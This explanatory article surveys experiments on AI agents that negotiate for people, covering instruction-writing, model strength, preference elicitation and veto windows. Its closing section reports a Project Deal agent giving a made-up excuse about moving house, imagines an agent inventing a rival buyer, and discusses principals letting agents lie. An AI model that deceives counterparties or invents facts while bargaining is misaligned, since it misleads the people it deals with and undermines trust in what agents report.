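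Earlier software had far less success with the same idea. Yang and Nyarko cite a later study of Inspire in which only 21 of the 163 pairs that reached an inefficient agreement improved it. Such systems relied on preferences that users had stated before the talks and might since have revised. Users also had to reopen the bargaining with each other to improve the agreement, whereas with GPT-4.1 they only had to answer some questions and then say yes or no.

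The timing also gives people less reason to be secretive. Suppose the buyer needs the domain for a product launch next week. Revealing this beforehand would let the seller hold out for more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can veto any increase, so admitting the deadline is safer. The seller may turn out to want a quick sale too.

Private information keeps some of its bargaining value even then, because the two sides still have to divide what the new contract adds. Suppose the bakery and the café have split both issues evenly, for 50 points each, and then speak to a go-between. If both are honest, it can propose payment on delivery with bread at 5 a.m., which is worth 80 points to each. But if the café claims to care equally about payment and delivery, this contract appears to be worth only 50 to it, no more than the deal it already has. The go-between might then give the café 15 days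 to pay. Both sides would accept, but the café would really get 85 points, 5 more than if it had been honest, and the bakery would get only 60, which is 20 fewer.

The people in the experiment had little reason to lie like this, because their instructions said they weren't competing with their partner for the bonus. They also had no score sheets, so the 87 percent shows that both sides usually thought the new contract was acceptable, not how much it was worth to them. Some of the extra satisfaction may have come from an interviewer's attention, since the other pairs had nothing comparable after their talks.

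### One car and hundreds of instructions

When a person delegates completely, their main contribution is the instructions. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2026) asked people to write instructions for one AI agent that would buy a used Toyota Camry and another that would sell it. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal between those prices created a joint surplus of $4,000. Participants could test their instructions in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. The agents then bargained with each other, and participants received a bonus based on the surplus their own agents earned. Another group bargained over the same car directly.

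The agents' results varied at least as much as those of people who bargained directly, even though all the participants had the same goal and the same facts. eLLMo, a company that sells simulated customers, summarizes the study in *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* and reports that the variance was 16.5 percent higher with agents. That makes the standard deviation about 8 percent larger, a fairly small difference. eLLMo also reports that 35 percent of deals between people split the surplus equally, compared with only about 14 percent of deals between agents.

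Agents that abandon equal splits make the result riskier for each principal, but they create more joint surplus only if they also reach agreement more often.

Much of the variation in results came from the instructions. Imas and colleagues converted each set of instructions into numbers representing its meaning, and these numbers explained about 63 percent of the variation. The writers' personal characteristics explained about 17 percent. eLLMo attributes 73 percent to everything specific to the writers on both sides. The company has an interest in reporting a large number because its products depend on the idea that instructions matter.

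Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to do what one wants "machine fluency". Some of what they measured may have been luck, because each person wrote only one final set of instructions per role, and a phrase that happened to work well would have helped in every negotiation that agent had. The comparison with people who bargained directly is also limited, because each of them had a single partner, so the experiment can't show how much of the variation in their results came from differences in skill.

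*Agentic Interactions* found that the gender and personality of the person who wrote an agent's instructions helped predict the results, even though the agents had no information about the writer. Some of these differences were the reverse of those in direct bargaining. According to eLLMo, women who sold the car themselves did worse than men, but women's selling agents did better than men's. Delegation can therefore change who is at a disadvantage, even when everyone uses the same software.

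### Instructions to be ruthless

A person can also write clear instructions based on a mistaken idea of how to bargain. *Advancing AI Negotiations* describes a competition in which people from around the world wrote instructions for agents that took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Vaccaro, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that many entrants expected ruthless agents to do best, but those that were "cold or ruthless tended to perform worse".

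*Advancing AI Negotiations* found that conversational features associated with warmth correlated with more deals, better terms and greater satisfaction. Long conversations, which the researchers associated with dominance, more often ended in impasse. If ruthlessness caused the worse results, the entrants who chose it made an error that their agents repeated in every negotiation. Someone bargaining in person might have noticed the other side losing patience and softened their tone.

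The causes are hard to separate, though. Agents may sound warmer because the talks are going well, and people who ask for warmth may write better instructions in other ways too. Warmth may also work unusually well on language models. Zhang and colleagues suspected that these models concede too much to opponents who sound warm.

### An office market run by agents

Instructions had less visible influence in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a market in which agents traded real belongings. In December 2025, the company's Claude model interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each, asking what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The agents then traded for a week without consulting anyone.

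Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and told employees only afterwards which one was real. In that version, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

In two of the other versions, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Newer models have since overtaken both. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large given that the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

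The higher price for the bike only moved $27 from the buyer to the seller. Employees with Opus also completed about two more deals each, which could have created extra surplus. But the agents were competing for the same goods, so some of those deals may have replaced ones that another employee would have made.

The employees with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, employees rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight employees had Opus in one version and Haiku in another. When Anthropic showed them what each model had bought and sold for them, without naming the models, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's.

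A coin tossed 28 times would give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, so these rankings don't establish whether people recognise a better agent. The employees may also have cared more about which goods they got than about a few dollars. Still, if people can't tell when an agent has bargained badly, they are unlikely to replace it or improve its instructions.

Asking for an aggressive agent had no statistically significant effect on an employee's chance of selling something or on the prices they paid as a buyer. Sellers who asked for one got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this was because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews, about $26 higher on average. The asking price they gave the agent seems to have mattered more than the instruction to be aggressive.

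Project Deal and the car experiment thus had nearly opposite results. In the car experiment, Imas and colleagues found that instructions mattered a great deal and better models made little difference. This may be because their participants wrote and tested a complete strategy for a single kind of sale. In Project Deal, Claude wrote the instructions from a short interview, which may have evened out differences in how well people could explain a strategy. Anthropic could also have missed a moderate effect, because only 69 people took part and they traded mostly cheap goods.

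The employees worked for the company that makes Claude and had volunteered to take part. They traded with colleagues, and their employer gave each of them $100 to spend. Most said they would do it again, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service, but people who work elsewhere may be less enthusiastic about letting an agent spend their money.

### What the agent doesn't know

One agent in Project Deal bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had apparently judged his taste well, but it had not learned from the interview that he didn't need another. A stronger bargainer with the same information might have bought the second snowboard for less.

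Anthropic's other staff market, Project Swap, used books to test how well agents understood what people wanted. The agents' rankings matched their principals' own on 61 percent of pairs of books, whereas guessing would be right about half the time. Missing information about the principals did more harm than poor trading. Like Project Deal, Project Swap relied on a small group of volunteers from one company, so the 61 percent may not apply to other people or goods. The result is still a reason not to judge an agent only by its skill at bargaining, because an agent can score well by its own utility function and still make a deal that is wrong for its principal, as with the baker who rushed through the program's questions.

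A longer interview would probably help, but it would use up some of the effort the principal hoped to save. Some preferences may also not exist yet. Kersten and Mallory argued that people can discover what they care about during the talks, and someone who delegates the talks misses that chance. It may be easier to react to a finished contract than to describe a good one in advance. This could be one reason Yang and Nyarko's go-between did so well, since it had an actual deal to ask about.

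Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise they call a veto window, in which the agent proposes a trade that goes ahead unless the principal objects within a set time. This would have given the snowboard's buyer a chance to stop the purchase. It works less well if principals feel obliged to check every trade, because the agent then saves them little effort and they may start rejecting good trades too.

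### Letting an agent lie

Principals must also decide whether their agents may deceive the other side. Earlier research had suggested that people behave more fairly when they bargain through an agent than when they bargain for themselves. Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) challenged this in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*. Across three studies, people's approval of deceptive tactics depended on their past experience of negotiating, and bargaining with an agent designed to give them a bad experience could change it. A buyer who has just lost money to a dishonest seller may therefore be more willing to let an agent lie to the next seller, even an honest one.

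Telling an agent to lie isn't necessarily an error in the sense used here, because a successful lie can raise the principal's own surplus. The café gained 5 points by lying to the go-between, but the bakery lost 20. If every agent lied, go-betweens would have little reliable information for finding good trades.

Agents can also say false things without being asked to. In Project Deal, an agent arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic thinks Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The false excuse did no harm, and the outing went ahead. But an agent selling a van could just as easily invent a second buyer, and its principal might not find out until the real buyer complained.
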